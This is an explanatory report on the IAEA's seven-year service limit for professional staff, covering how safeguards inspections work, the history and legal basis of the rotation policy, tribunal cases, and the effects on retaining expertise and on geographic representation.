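# The IAEA's Seven-Year Staff Limit and the Retention of Safeguards Expertise

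## The IAEA and the people who carry out its inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes civil uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, include inspections, measurements and analysis. The agency opened in 1957, four years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. It normally employs its professional staff, including inspectors, for no more than seven years. How much that limit harms the agency's work depends on what these people do and how hard they are to replace.

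### Who runs the agency

All member states (181 in December 2025, according to CNN) sit in the General Conference, which meets every September. The Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries and meets about five times a year, directs most of the agency's work. The General Conference elects some of the Board's members, and the outgoing Board designates the rest. The Board receives the safeguards findings and decides how to respond to a state that has broken its obligations.

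The Director General runs the Secretariat, the agency's staff, and makes the appointments. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since December 2019. Governments care a lot about who gets the senior jobs. *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026) describes how Grossi chose Alexey Ferapontov, a deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator whom Ukraine has sanctioned, for one of the agency's highest positions and dismissed the row as a routine personnel matter.

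One department, headed by Deputy Director General Massimo Aparo, handles the IAEA's safeguards work. In *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*, Aparo describes its two halves as operations divisions, which carry out the physical inspections, and technical divisions, which supply equipment and analysis. The department also has regional offices in Canada and Japan and laboratories at Seibersdorf, 35 kilometres from Vienna.

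### What a state signs

Inspectors have only the access that a state has agreed to give them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges every other party to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under such an agreement the state declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and lets the agency verify the declaration.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and that three NPT members had yet to bring the required agreement into force. Not all 191 agreements are comprehensive. The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards voluntarily, and India, Israel and Pakistan accept them only on particular items. Another 99 states have a comprehensive agreement but so little nuclear material that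 a "small quantities protocol" suspends most of the agreement's routine requirements. Thirteen of these still use an old text under which the IAEA gets no opening inventory and has no right to verify anything, so it draws no conclusion about them. The agency has equipment in only 59 states, which better indicates where it does its regular inspection work.

A state's declaration can be false in two ways. Its figures may be wrong, as when a state declares 40 kilograms of enriched uranium and holds 35, or it may leave out a building even though all its figures are right. Inspectors check the declaration's correctness by measuring what is at the declared sites. To check its completeness, the agency has to look for undeclared activities, meaning nuclear work that the state was obliged to report and did not. There is no obvious place to look, so the agency relies mostly on indirect traces. It did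 little of this before 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme prompted it to reform.

The main legal result of those reforms is the Additional Protocol, a supplement that a state may choose to sign. A state that signs reports on much more than its nuclear material, including fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also grants inspectors "complementary access". World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* describes this as entry to a location within 24 hours, and in some cases on as little as two hours' notice. By mid-2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, 138 of them alongside a comprehensive agreement.

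The IAEA's conclusions about a state depend on which of these documents are in force. For 31 states with a comprehensive agreement and no protocol, the IAEA concluded for 2024 only that the declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Where both are in force, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, with no sign of anything undeclared. The EU (2026) told the Board in June 2026 that the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63. So for nearly half the states with a protocol, the agency has not yet concluded that the declarations are complete.

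Staff departures probably affect checks of correctness and completeness differently. Checking correctness is close to auditing, so a newcomer can do much of it with a good manual. Assessing completeness requires a judgement about one particular country, and a person who has watched that country for years knows things about it that are hard to write down.

### One inspection cycle

A hypothetical state has one enrichment plant, a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can enrich uranium modestly for reactor fuel or highly for a bomb.

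The safeguards cycle starts with the state's own accounting authority, which measures the nuclear material that the country received, produced, shipped or lost and compiles a report, according to *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The authority sends the report to the IAEA along with design information on the plant and the extra declarations that the Additional Protocol requires. States can now send most of this information through a secure web portal, which 127 of them had joined by the end of June 2025.

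In Vienna, the work passes to a state evaluation group, a team of safeguards staff with different specialities who follow one country. They list the routes by which the state could get material for a weapon, using declared plants, secret ones or both, and estimate how long each would take. The IAEA sorts the routes into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five) and long term (five or more). It puts more inspection effort into short routes and sensitive material. The group then chooses the safeguards measures and writes them into an annual plan.

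The team needs an enrichment expert to judge whether a country has the industry, equipment and know-how to build a secret enrichment plant, and how fast the plant would run. Reactors and reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel) need their own experts. The IAEA has tried to make these estimates depend less on individual judgment. Specialists lent by 13 countries and the European Commission helped it define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing one "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material needed for a first bomb. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the revised method to 45 states. The model gives every team the same starting point, but each team still has to decide how closely the country it is assessing resembles the model.

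The inspector then travels to the site. A routine inspection checks the state's declarations. An ad hoc inspection covers the state's initial report and changes since then, and the agency can call for a special inspection when it considers the information it has inadequate. Inspectors also compare the plant with its declared design to see whether anyone has added pipework or moved a wall. They go through the operator's books, count cylinders, and measure some of them from outside with radiation detectors. They check the footage from the agency's cameras and the seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. They also collect samples, and in an enrichment plant they can measure the enrichment of process samples on the spot, which avoids the delay of shipping them.

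How often inspections must take place depends on how quickly the material could be made into a weapon. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, and it reminded Iran of this goal in July 2025 (IAEA, 2026). In 2023, by the IAEA's own count, its staff carried out 3,136 field verifications and spent 14,302 days in the field. That is an average of about 52 days for each of the roughly 275 inspectors in its core group, not counting travel and paperwork.

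The samples go to Seibersdorf and to a network of 26 qualified laboratories in member states and at the European Commission. Some are samples of the nuclear material itself, which show whether a cylinder's contents match its label. The others are environmental samples, typically wipes from surfaces in and around the plant, where uranium particles too small to see settle and are very hard to clean away. An environmental sample analyst measures the particles' isotopes and assesses whether the plant's declared history could have produced them. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs an explanation if the state has only ever declared enrichment to 5 per cent at that plant. The explanation may be innocent, such as second-hand equipment that arrived contaminated, and distinguishing such cases from undeclared activity is a large part of the analyst's skill. The laboratories are also learning to determine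 a particle's age, which would help to test a state's account of when its nuclear activities took place.

Meanwhile a material balance analyst works on the accounts. The arithmetic is that of a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For whole fuel assemblies the answer should be zero, because they can be counted individually. In a plant that handles gas, powder or liquid it is rarely zero, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the inside of the pipes. If a plant processes 1,000 kilograms of uranium in a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, ten kilograms could go missing without exceeding the measurement error. The analyst uses statistics to decide whether a gap is measurement error or a real loss, and whether a series of small gaps falls in one direction more often than chance would explain. The IAEA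 routinely prepares such an evaluation for every plant of this kind that holds or processes more than one significant quantity.

None of this would reveal a second plant nearby, so the group also searches trade data, open publications and commercial satellite images. An imagery analyst compares images of the same place over months or years, looking for a new road, a power line bigger than the building seems to need, or freshly dug earth beside a hill. The agency acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023 and more than 2,800 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), while field verifications fell slightly to just under 3,000. Software does some of the initial sorting of open-source material, but an analyst still validates each item before it counts as relevant.

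At the end of the cycle, the state evaluation group combines its findings in a report. Committees from several of the agency's departments regularly review these reports, and each year separate teams from the Department of Safeguards re-examine the evaluations of selected states. The agency presents its conclusions for all states to the Board in the Safeguards Implementation Report, usually in June of the following year. Sometimes it cannot draw a conclusion. For 2025, as the EU noted with concern, it could draw none about nuclear material previously declared at several Iranian facilities, because Iran had not let it verify the stock of highly enriched uranium.

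### Contracts and numbers

Like other international organisations, the IAEA has two main classes of staff. Professional staff, who include the inspectors and analysts described above, are internationally recruited specialists and managers on grades P1 to P5, or D1 and D2 for directors. The agency recruits general service staff locally for clerical, administrative and technical support work. The seven-year limit applies to professional staff.

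Professional staff hold fixed-term contracts, which the agency may extend but does not promise to. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) counts professional staff as "regular" if the agency hired them by the standard procedure, pays them from the regular budget and employs them on a fixed-term contract of at least a year. This excludes quite a few people who do professional work. Some staff have temporary contracts or depend on extra money from governments. Sixteen member states can send junior professional officers at their own expense. The agency also had 280 consultants on 1 June 2025, who were hired for defined tasks and do not count as staff.

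The newest dated figures for the Department of Safeguards are the approximate totals for the department and its inspectors that the IAEA published in the October 2022 issue of its Bulletin. The usual figure for the agency's whole workforce comes from the press, and *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) repeats it.

| Group | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
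| Whole agency | about 2,500 (press figure) | June 2026 | Di Sario |
| Regular professional staff | 1,136 | 1 June 2025 | IAEA |
| Department of Safeguards | about 870 | October 2022 | IAEA |
| Inspectors | about 275 | October 2022 | IAEA |

The staffing report covers two years at a time, so the 2025 edition is still current. It lists 1,335 regular professional posts, of which 199 were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier. The agency says this is because tight budgets delayed recruitment. About one post in seven was therefore vacant for reasons that may be unrelated to the seven-year limit, and any estimate of the limit's effects has to allow for that.

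The IAEA's figure of 275 inspectors covers a core group that it regularly sends into the field. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350, perhaps because it uses a looser definition.

Inspectors make up a little under a third of the department, according to the agency's figures. The rest are analysts, laboratory scientists, equipment technicians, programmers, managers and support staff. Those 600 or so people do so many kinds of work that the group who know any one speciality well, such as reading uranium particles or judging a centrifuge programme, cannot be large.

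## How the seven-year limit works

At the IAEA, "rotation" means that staff leave the agency, whereas in most UN organisations it means that they move to another job or city within the same organisation. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, or JIU (2012), which reviews management across the UN system, noted this difference when it examined the agency. It also noted that some of the IAEA's professional staff must leave after a fixed number of years, while others may stay until they retire. Formally, the Director General makes all the contract decisions that determine which group a specialist is in.

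### From the first contract to the last

New professionals typically start on a three-year fixed-term appointment, according to the IAEA's recruitment page, *Professional staff*. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019), a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), gives the initial term as two or three years. If the person performs well enough, the agency then extends the contract by one or two years at a time, up to a total of seven years, after which the person has to leave.

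An inspector who joins on 1 March 2027 with a three-year contract and receives two extensions of two years each will normally finish her tour of service at the end of February 2034. If she started with a two-year contract and received one-year extensions, she would need five of them to reach the same date, so the agency would have five occasions to let her go instead of two.

According to JIU, the normal tour of service is five years, which the agency may exceptionally extend by up to two more. The undated recruitment page instead gives seven years as the normal maximum. The agency may have changed the norm after 2012, but more likely the exception had become routine long before, since a dispute that reached court in 2005 already depended on a normal tour of up to seven years.

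The performance condition probably stops few people from getting an extension. A manager who wants to refuse one for poor work needs a written record of that work, and Rockwood and colleagues report that by most accounts IAEA managers do not usually document performance, good or bad. The law also makes refusal harder. The ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes from the IAEA and many other international bodies, does not let an organisation end an appointment for poor performance without a warning and a fair chance to improve.

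*Semi-Annual Review International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal 104th Session* (Fauth, 2011) describes the case of a spokesman at the International Criminal Court who joined in January 2005 and received a critical appraisal a year later. His supervisor promised him some months to improve and a review in mid-April, but in February the court told him that it would not extend his contract. The ILO Administrative Tribunal found this an abuse of authority and awarded him €7,500 in material damages and €2,000 in moral damages. An IAEA manager with a mediocre inspector in her fourth year therefore has some reason to sign the extension and let the seven-year limit end the inspector's employment.

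The IAEA does not have to dismiss staff when their last contract expires. Under *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (IAEA, 1975), the agency owed no notice of termination to staff whose fixed-term contracts expired on schedule. Only staff whose appointments the Director General had cut short could receive a termination indemnity.

### Staying longer

The main way to stay beyond seven years is a long-term contract, which runs for five years and which the Director General may extend repeatedly until the holder reaches retirement age. According to JIU, the Joint Advisory Panel on Professional Staff meets twice a year to discuss each case and make a recommendation, and the Director General then decides. Around 2012 he was approving about 20 to 25 people after each meeting, or 40 to 50 a year.

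The criteria are in the agency's Staff Rules. The Director General may grant a long-term contract where the agency needs "continuity in essential functions", or for another compelling reason in its interest. The panel considers whether the particular post needs continuity, whether the person's conduct and performance have been excellent, and whether their technical skills will remain useful for as long as they are likely to serve. The last of these is hard to judge, because someone who gets a long-term contract at 42 could stay for twenty years. The agency will probably still need people who can interpret uranium particles by then, but it may not need deep knowledge of one model of surveillance camera.

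A staff member who meets all of these criteria still cannot tell how likely she is to get a long-term contract. JIU found no written policy on how many people may hold one. Successive Directors General had followed an informal guideline of 40 per cent of regular professional staff. The share had moved between 35 and 40 per cent, and was 39.5 per cent in October 2011.

The agency distributed these contracts unevenly. In November 2011, 54 per cent of the 419 professionals in the Department of Safeguards had one, or about 226 people. The figure was 29 per cent for the Department of Management and the Director General's offices combined, and 18 per cent for the four remaining departments. Safeguards staff thus held roughly six in ten of the agency's long-term contracts. At that time, the seven-year limit therefore had the least effect in the department that employs the inspectors.

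JIU's figures on departures suggest that, under the informal ceiling, new long-term contracts were granted roughly as retirements freed places. In 2011, 5.1 per cent of the roughly 950 professional staff retired. That is about 48 people, close to the number of new long-term contracts that the Director General was granting each year. Most retirees must have been on long-term contracts, unless they joined in their fifties, so each retirement would have freed roughly one place. The match could be a coincidence. If it is not, a specialist's chance of staying depended partly on how many colleagues retired that year, which is not among the criteria in the Staff Rules.

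The same figures show that the limit removed few people. JIU puts the number who left because of rotation in 2011 at fewer than 34, or less than 3.6 per cent. This is an upper bound because it includes resignations as well as expired contracts, and expired contracts alone account for about 20 people. If every professional had left on reaching seven years, at least 135 would have left in an average year. The agency also forecast that 550 of its 950 regular professionals would leave within seven years. That is nearly 80 a year, including retirements, which is about the same pace as in 2011.

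The other way past the limit is to change jobs. Under the agency's written rotation policy, a professional can start a new tour of service after being selected for a vacant post outside their own division, provided that the new functions are unrelated to the old ones. The count then restarts. This helps the agency keep a capable person but does little to retain specialist knowledge, because the closer the new job is to the old one, the weaker the claim to a new tour. For example, an enrichment analyst could get another seven years by moving to an unrelated post in nuclear safety, but not by moving to a neighbouring division to do enrichment analysis.

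Because the Director General has so much discretion over extensions, governments watch who gets them. Findlay's *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (2012) describes a leaked 2009 cable from the US mission in Vienna, written when Yukiya Amano was about to succeed Mohamed ElBaradei. Several senior officials had recently received promotions, contract extensions or both, and the mission worried that this would delay Amano's own appointments. It was mainly concerned about officials whom Washington had found troublesome over Iran and Iraq.

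Staff also have reason to want clearer decisions about extensions. In 2019, Rockwood and colleagues recommended that the agency identify the posts that need specialised training and institutional memory, and let people in them stay longer if their performance justified it. They also recommended making the criteria for extensions transparent, which suggests that staff did not understand how the agency applied them.

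### Is there a seven-year rule?

Rockwood and colleagues also note that people often speak of "the seven-year rule", "although no such formal rule exists". JIU had earlier said that the limit was in the agency's Staff Regulations and Staff Rules, citing one rule by number. As written, the two accounts conflict, but they are easier to reconcile once one knows who makes each kind of rule at the IAEA and how much each kind specifies.

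The Statute, the agency's founding treaty, ranks above its other rules. Article VII commits the agency to the principle of keeping its "permanent staff" to a minimum but gives no number of years. "Permanent staff" could mean the whole workforce or only people with permanent contracts. JIU treats the article as the origin of the rotation policy, which makes sense only on the second reading.

The Board of Governors approves the Staff Regulations. In the 1975 edition, Regulation 3.03 repeats the Statute's principle in a softer form, saying that the agency should keep permanent staff to the minimum "compatible with the efficient operation of the Agency". The principle opens a provision on types of appointment, so the Board evidently had contracts in mind as well as headcount. The 1975 edition footnotes every change made since 1957, and this provision has no footnote, so the wording dates from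 the agency's first year.

Regulation 3.03 capped a single fixed-term appointment at five years, which may be where the five-year tour came from, but it did not limit total service. The Director General could renew an appointment as often as he liked or grant a permanent one, normally after two years' probation. A fixed-term appointment carried no "expectation of, or right to" an extension, however many the person had already had. Elsewhere the Board asked the Director General to give the fullest regard to serving staff when he filled vacancies, without prejudice to the recruitment of "fresh talent". The agency was therefore trying to combine experience with renewal from the start, and it left the Director General to decide the balance.

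The Director General also writes the Staff Rules, which must be consistent with the Board's regulations. The criteria for long-term contracts are in Staff Rule 3.03.1, whose number shows that it elaborates Regulation 3.03. A Director General who wanted to exempt environmental sample analysts, for example, could probably do so through individual long-term contracts without anyone else's approval. Whether the Director General could abolish the general limit alone depends on whether it is in the Board's regulations or the Staff Rules. JIU cites the two together, so its citation does not show which one contains the limit.

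The limit has a legal basis, so Rockwood and colleagues go too far if they mean that it is only a custom. They are right that no rule forces every professional out after seven years. The limit is a default. Staff members are not entitled to an eighth year, but the Director General can grant one. The word "normally" on the recruitment page is therefore accurate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, by contrast, has a seven-year total in its staff regulations.

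### How inspectors came under the limit

At first, the agency applied the policy to its scientific staff. According to Rockwood and colleagues, it exempted safeguards inspectors in practice, because it valued their memory of past cases and because recruiting and training them was expensive. The 1975 regulations allowed the agency to keep renewing an inspector's contract.

By the 1990s, repeated renewal had become a legal risk. In Judgment 1317 of January 1994, summarised in the *Juridical Yearbook* (United Nations, 1994), the Tribunal decided the case of an engineer whom the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) had employed on fixed-term appointments since 1982 and then let go in a reorganisation. Even where the staff regulations say that a contract lapses on its end date, the Tribunal treats non-renewal as a decision that the staff member can challenge. It examines whether the organisation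 followed its procedures, gave reasonable notice, explained its reasons, got the facts right and acted in its own interest without abusing its power.

The ITU had explained almost nothing, and the Tribunal awarded the engineer three years' pay, less what he had earned elsewhere in the meantime. It would not reinstate him, partly because he had always known that his position was precarious. But it said it might reinstate someone on a fixed-term contract in exceptional circumstances, such as when an organisation made a practice of using these contracts for continuing administrative duties. This exception was relevant to the IAEA, whose inspectors did the same permanent job on one temporary contract after another.

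Rockwood and colleagues report that the Tribunal went further in other cases than in the ITU judgment. It found several times, they say, that regular extensions over around seven years had created an expectation of another extension, despite the sentence in IAEA contracts that denies any such expectation. The ITU judgment gave the engineer only a right to reasons and a proper procedure, and left the organisation free to end his employment.

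The IAEA lost a case of its own on the same day in 1994. Judgment 1312 concerned Jiang, a Chinese citizen who had joined the agency as a translator in February 1988 on a three-year contract. He went home on leave in June 1989, and the Chinese authorities did not let him leave the country. Jiang wrote that he could not get a card certifying that he had taken no part in the recent "counterrevolutionary rebellion". The government told the agency that he could not leave until his divorce was settled.

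The agency extended Jiang's contract by a year, to February 1992, and sent its personnel director to China to look into the matter. It then declined to extend the contract again, citing among other reasons a "long-standing practice" of rotation under which Chinese translators had served between three and five years. Jiang would have completed four years when the extension ended.

According to the United Nations summary, the Tribunal found that the policy was not long-standing for translators and that the agency had applied it inconsistently. Even if translators did serve only three to five years, the Tribunal saw no reason why Jiang had to leave after four. It also found that his divorce was not a proper ground for the decision, since only his employer could judge whether his private life affected his work. The Tribunal sent the case back so that the agency could restore his contractual rights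 while it clarified his position, and awarded him 5,000 Swiss francs in costs.

Rockwood and colleagues cite this judgment to support their statement that inspectors were exempt. The UN summary covers only translators, so the evidence for the exemption is weaker than the footnote suggests, although the practice is plausible. The case is better evidence that an informal rotation policy was hard to defend in court. The agency could not point to a text that set how long a translator might serve, and its past practice with translators was inconsistent. If the IAEA wanted to go on limiting service, it would be much safer with a written limit that it applied to everyone.

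Rockwood and colleagues, drawing on Findlay, write that ElBaradei formally established the seven-year rule in response to the staff appeals of the 1990s. He must have done so between 1998 and about 2004, because he became Director General in December 1997 and the Tribunal ruled in 2005 on a dispute in which the agency had already applied a written policy.

Inspectors came under the limit later. Rockwood and colleagues, writing in 2019, put the change within "the last decade", which would mean 2009 or after. It may have begun slightly earlier, because *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*, a 2008 article in Issues in Science and Technology, already named personnel rules that denied the agency the best-qualified inspectors as one cause of a crisis in safeguards. Some of those rules may not have concerned length of service, but Rockwood and colleagues cite the article for this objection to the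 rotation policy. A date around 2008 or 2009 fits both sources.

Inspectors who had joined under the old practice would have had little ground for a legal challenge. The Tribunal generally lets an organisation change its staff rules for people already in service, unless the change affects a fundamental term of employment, one that led a person to take the job or stay in it. Fauth reports a case in which staff of the Pan American Health Organization tried and failed to keep a redundancy procedure on this ground, even though the procedure was in the written rules. The inspectors' exemption would have been harder to defend, because it existed only in practice and their contracts denied any expectation of extension.

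JIU found that more than half of all safeguards professionals still held long-term contracts in November 2011, which seems inconsistent with this chronology. The main explanation is probably that a new limit on service takes years to change the makeup of the staff. An inspector who joined in 2009 would not have reached seven years until 2016, and colleagues who already had long-term contracts could stay until they retired, so the 2011 workforce still largely reflected the old practice. JIU's figure also covers analysts, managers and laboratory scientists as well as inspectors. If the agency has granted fewer long-term contracts to inspectors since then, the share of Department of Safeguards professionals who hold them will have fallen below 54 per cent, and the limit will affect safeguards work more today than it did in 2011.

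### Judgment 2437: a broken promise and a new job

The 2005 dispute shows how the contract sequence and its exceptions worked for one senior IAEA professional, at grade P5. The Law Office of Laurence C. Fauth's *Semi-Annual Review International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal 99th Session* (2005) summarises the case from the viewpoint of a lawyer who plainly sympathises with staff. The man's managers assured him that he would get a long-term contract, but the agency instead offered him a final one-year extension, which he signed.

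The agency then selected him for a vacant post in a different division, with different duties, which entitled him to a new tour of service under the rotation policy. It gave him the post but not the new tour, so his employment would still end on the same date. He appealed against both decisions, first to the agency's Joint Appeals Board, which sided with the agency, and then to the Tribunal.

He lost on the long-term contract because he objected too late. Staff have a limited time to ask the Director General to review a decision, and the Tribunal counted it from the day he signed the one-year extension. The Tribunal therefore never decided whether the managers' assurances had bound the agency. The ruling is a serious warning to other staff, who would have to object to a final extension while they are still employed, still hope for something better and have every reason to stay on good terms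 with the people in charge.

He won on the question of the new tour of service. The agency argued that the policy covered only staff it had selected through a competition. The Tribunal answered that the text was plain and contained no such condition, and there was evidence of a competition in any case. The Joint Appeals Board had concluded that his old and new duties were related, but he showed that it had compared the wrong job descriptions, which the Tribunal called a manifest error.

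The Tribunal set the decision aside and ordered the agency to pay him three years' salary and benefits, €10,000 in moral damages and €10,000 in costs. A first appointment usually lasts three years, so he received roughly what he would have earned in the first contract of a new tour. The award was also far larger than the one to the spokesman at the International Criminal Court, who had lost only the chance of an extension. According to Fauth, the Tribunal compensates only for that lost chance when an organisation wrongly refuses an ordinary extension, because nobody can assume that a properly made decision would have favoured the staff member. The IAEA official had met the written conditions for a new tour, so there was little doubt that he would have received one.

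Eleven years after Jiang, the Tribunal was enforcing the rotation policy as written. It stopped the agency from adding a condition that the policy did not contain, but did not question the agency's right to limit service. The same literal reading would go against a staff member whose new job resembled the old one. The Tribunal dismissed a later IAEA complaint in Judgment 2702, which Fauth files under "Tenure policy".

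## The reasons given for rotating staff

The IAEA's recruitment page gives two reasons for the rotation policy. Member states get their nationals back with new expertise, and the agency gets a steady supply of fresh knowledge. The page offers no evidence for either. *Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (Zhang and Inomata, 2012), written for the JIU, adds that rotation opens posts to a wider range of people, saves money and may help with poor performers. Other writers say it frees senior posts and protects the agency from claims to permanent employment. Several of these reasons have little to do with the quality of nuclear inspections.

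### Taking expertise home

The first reason is that the agency serves partly as a training scheme. A radiochemist from a country with a small nuclear programme works in Vienna for seven years, then goes home and improves the national laboratory or the authority that accounts for the country's nuclear material. The agency also benefits, because a competent authority sends it better declarations. Many countries need the help. Rockwood and colleagues report that at the end of 2017 a quarter of the states with safeguards agreements had no such authority and no responsible contact point.

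For this to work, the radiochemist has to go home, find a job that uses what she learned, and come from a country where that knowledge was scarce. Only a minority of leavers seem to meet the last condition. According to the IAEA's 2025 staffing report, the agency had 386 regular professional staff from developing countries in June 2023, appointed 81 more over the next two years, and ended with 397. About 70 must therefore have left, some of them to retire. That is about 35 a year across 122 developing member states. The other 180 or so leavers came from richer countries, where one more nuclear specialist usually makes less difference.

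The staffing report counts leavers but does not record where they went. Zhang and Inomata list hardship among the policy's drawbacks because some former staff cannot find suitable work. Those people are probably not passing on much expertise. The most favourable evidence is an observation by the political scientists Jönsson and Bolin, whom Findlay cites. In 1988 they described an "alumni effect", in which a network of former staff in national nuclear bodies strengthened the Secretariat in its dealings with the Board of Governors. That was about two decades before the limit reached inspectors, so the network can hardly have depended on inspectors leaving after seven years.

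A returning inspector also knows how the agency looks for undeclared activities, which is useful to a government that wants either to improve its reporting or to hide something.

### Keeping knowledge fresh

According to Findlay, the agency believed from the beginning that a technical body needed a constant flow of new professionals to keep up with its field. Zhang and Inomata write that recruits come from working laboratories and nuclear plants, so they know current practice and their counterparts in member states respect them as equals.

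This matters more in jobs where knowledge goes out of date quickly. An imagery analyst who left the satellite industry in 2019 has missed far more by 2026 than a material balance analyst who left a university statistics department the same year, because the arithmetic of measurement error changes slowly. Findlay notes that nuclear science and engineering are no longer considered cutting-edge, although renewed interest in nuclear power is producing new designs that the agency has to understand. A single limit for all professionals does not account for these differences. Staff can also update their knowledge without leaving for good, for example by spending a year at a national facility.

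Complaints about inspectors give mixed support to the argument. Rockwood and colleagues mention a few inspectors who did not know a plant's safety requirements, and others who did not know the legal limits on what they could ask for. Recent industry experience would help with the first problem, but people tend to overcome the second by staying at the agency longer.

Rotation also requires enough recruits, because a departure brings in fresh knowledge only if someone fills the post. Rockwood and colleagues describe a shrinking pool of people with operational experience, and Findlay warned in an interview with Mintz for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that a growing nuclear industry would draw talent away from the agency. Between June 2023 and June 2025, 249 people left regular professional posts and the agency appointed 175. The agency attributes the rise in vacancies to its budget, so this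 is not evidence that rotation itself has failed.

Zhang and Inomata also argue that turnover lets the agency change its mix of skills when its work changes. This is plausible because a manager who needs a programmer more than a camera technician can rewrite the job description when the technician leaves. Without rotation, the manager might have to wait for a retirement or retrain the technician.

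The Secretariat's estimate of the savings from rotation is small and may be too high. The Secretariat compared employing one person for 14 years with employing two people for seven years each. The second arrangement added €74,000 in costs and saved €150,000, for a net saving of €76,000, or about €5,400 a year for each post. If the calculation left out the time newcomers need to learn the job, a few months of slow work by a newcomer could cancel that saving.

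### Sharing out the posts

Governments have their own interest in turnover. In September 2023 the General Conference asked the Director General to recruit more people from developing countries and from states with few or no nationals on the staff, using the openings that retirements and the rotation policy would create. More than a decade earlier, the Secretariat had told member states that the high turnover it expected up to 2018 was a unique opportunity to put forward candidates.

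The figures since then allow a rough test of whether turnover broadens the staff.

| Regular professional staff | June 2011 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | 151 | 180 |
| Member states with at least one national on the staff | 105 (70%) | 108 (60%) |
| Staff from developing countries | 32% | 34.9% |
| Far East: posts below its share | 12 | 52 |
| North America: posts below its share | 27 | 31 |

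*Sources: Zhang and Inomata for 2011, IAEA for 2025. The definition of a developing country may have changed between the two dates.*

Over 14 years, the number of countries represented on the agency's staff rose by three, while its membership grew by 29 countries. The share of staff from developing countries rose by about three percentage points. That share might have fallen without rotation, but these are small results for a policy that supporters defend partly as a way to broaden geographic representation.

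A lack of openings does not explain them. About 78 professionals will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027. If retirements ran at the same pace in the previous two years, they account for only about a third of the 249 departures, and most of the rest were probably expired contracts and resignations. Retirement has a larger share in the agency's forecast. The agency expects 360 people to leave within seven years, of whom 277 will retire and 83 are on a final contract. But that count omits everyone who has yet to reach a final contract, such as a person who joined in 2024 and will have to leave in 2031.

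The shortage is mainly due to a lack of candidates. People from 173 of the 180 member states applied, but 44 developing countries accounted for about 90 per cent of applications from the developing world. Nearly two-thirds of regular professional staff are at grade P4 or above, which requires an advanced degree and at least seven years of relevant experience. Countries without a nuclear programme have few such people. The agency held recruitment missions, in person or online, for 15 countries during the two years. None of these countries was in Africa or Latin America, partly because the agency generally depends on a government to invite it and pay for the mission.

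The agency's hiring of women shows how much turnover can change the makeup of a staff when candidates are available and managers are determined to hire them. Women held 24 per cent of regular professional posts in 2011. By June 2025 they made up 51.3 per cent of a group that also includes temporary staff, having received 148 of the 175 regular appointments in the preceding two years. Grossi had set parity as a goal, and the vacancies let him reach it without dismissing anyone.

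The General Conference also wants more staff from under-represented regions and from member states that have none, and these goals compete for the same vacancies. The agency judges whether a region is under-represented by comparing its number of staff with its share of contributions to the regular budget. By this measure, the Far East and North America, which include some of the largest contributors, are short of staff. The Far East's shortfall has probably grown partly because China now pays much more. Hiring a Japanese analyst reduces that shortfall but doesn't help the 72 member states that have no national on the regular professional staff.

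Rotation can even reduce representation for states with the fewest staff. In June 2025, eighteen states, including Iraq, Jamaica and Norway, each had only one national in a regular professional post. If that person leaves at the seven-year limit, the state will have none unless the agency hires another.

Recruitment from the target countries has improved recently. The agency offered posts to about 54 of the 131 recommended candidates from unrepresented and under-represented states (41 per cent), compared with about 23 offers in the previous two years. Better outreach and selection may explain this more than the limit does, since the limit was in force throughout.

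Findlay reports that developing countries like the rotation policy because it gives their nationals more chances to work in Vienna. Western governments, he says, often find it the most aggravating part of the agency's management. A former US State Department official told him that changing the seven-year rule would be the most important recommendation he could make. Zhang and Inomata found that most of the government representatives they met wanted to keep the policy, but few were available to meet. The countries they name are China, Egypt, India, South Korea and South Africa. Most of the staff who answered their survey opposed the policy or wanted it reformed.

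### An exit that needs no judgement

Rockwood and colleagues give the further argument that a limit reduces the risk of staff "retiring in place", or staying in their posts and blocking promotion or recruitment after they have stopped contributing much. A fixed limit guarantees that such people will eventually leave, without anyone having to prove that their work was bad.

Weak management probably explains much of this appeal. In 2002 the Swiss consultancy MANNET reviewed the agency and, in Findlay's account, criticised its managers for failing to deal with "chronic underperformance". It found that staff ignored rules they disagreed with and suffered no consequences. The agency's external auditor later recommended that it make more use of its existing powers to dismiss poor performers. Managers could therefore remove people but were reluctant to do so. Apparently, they were still routinely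 leaving performance undocumented when Rockwood and colleagues wrote in 2019.

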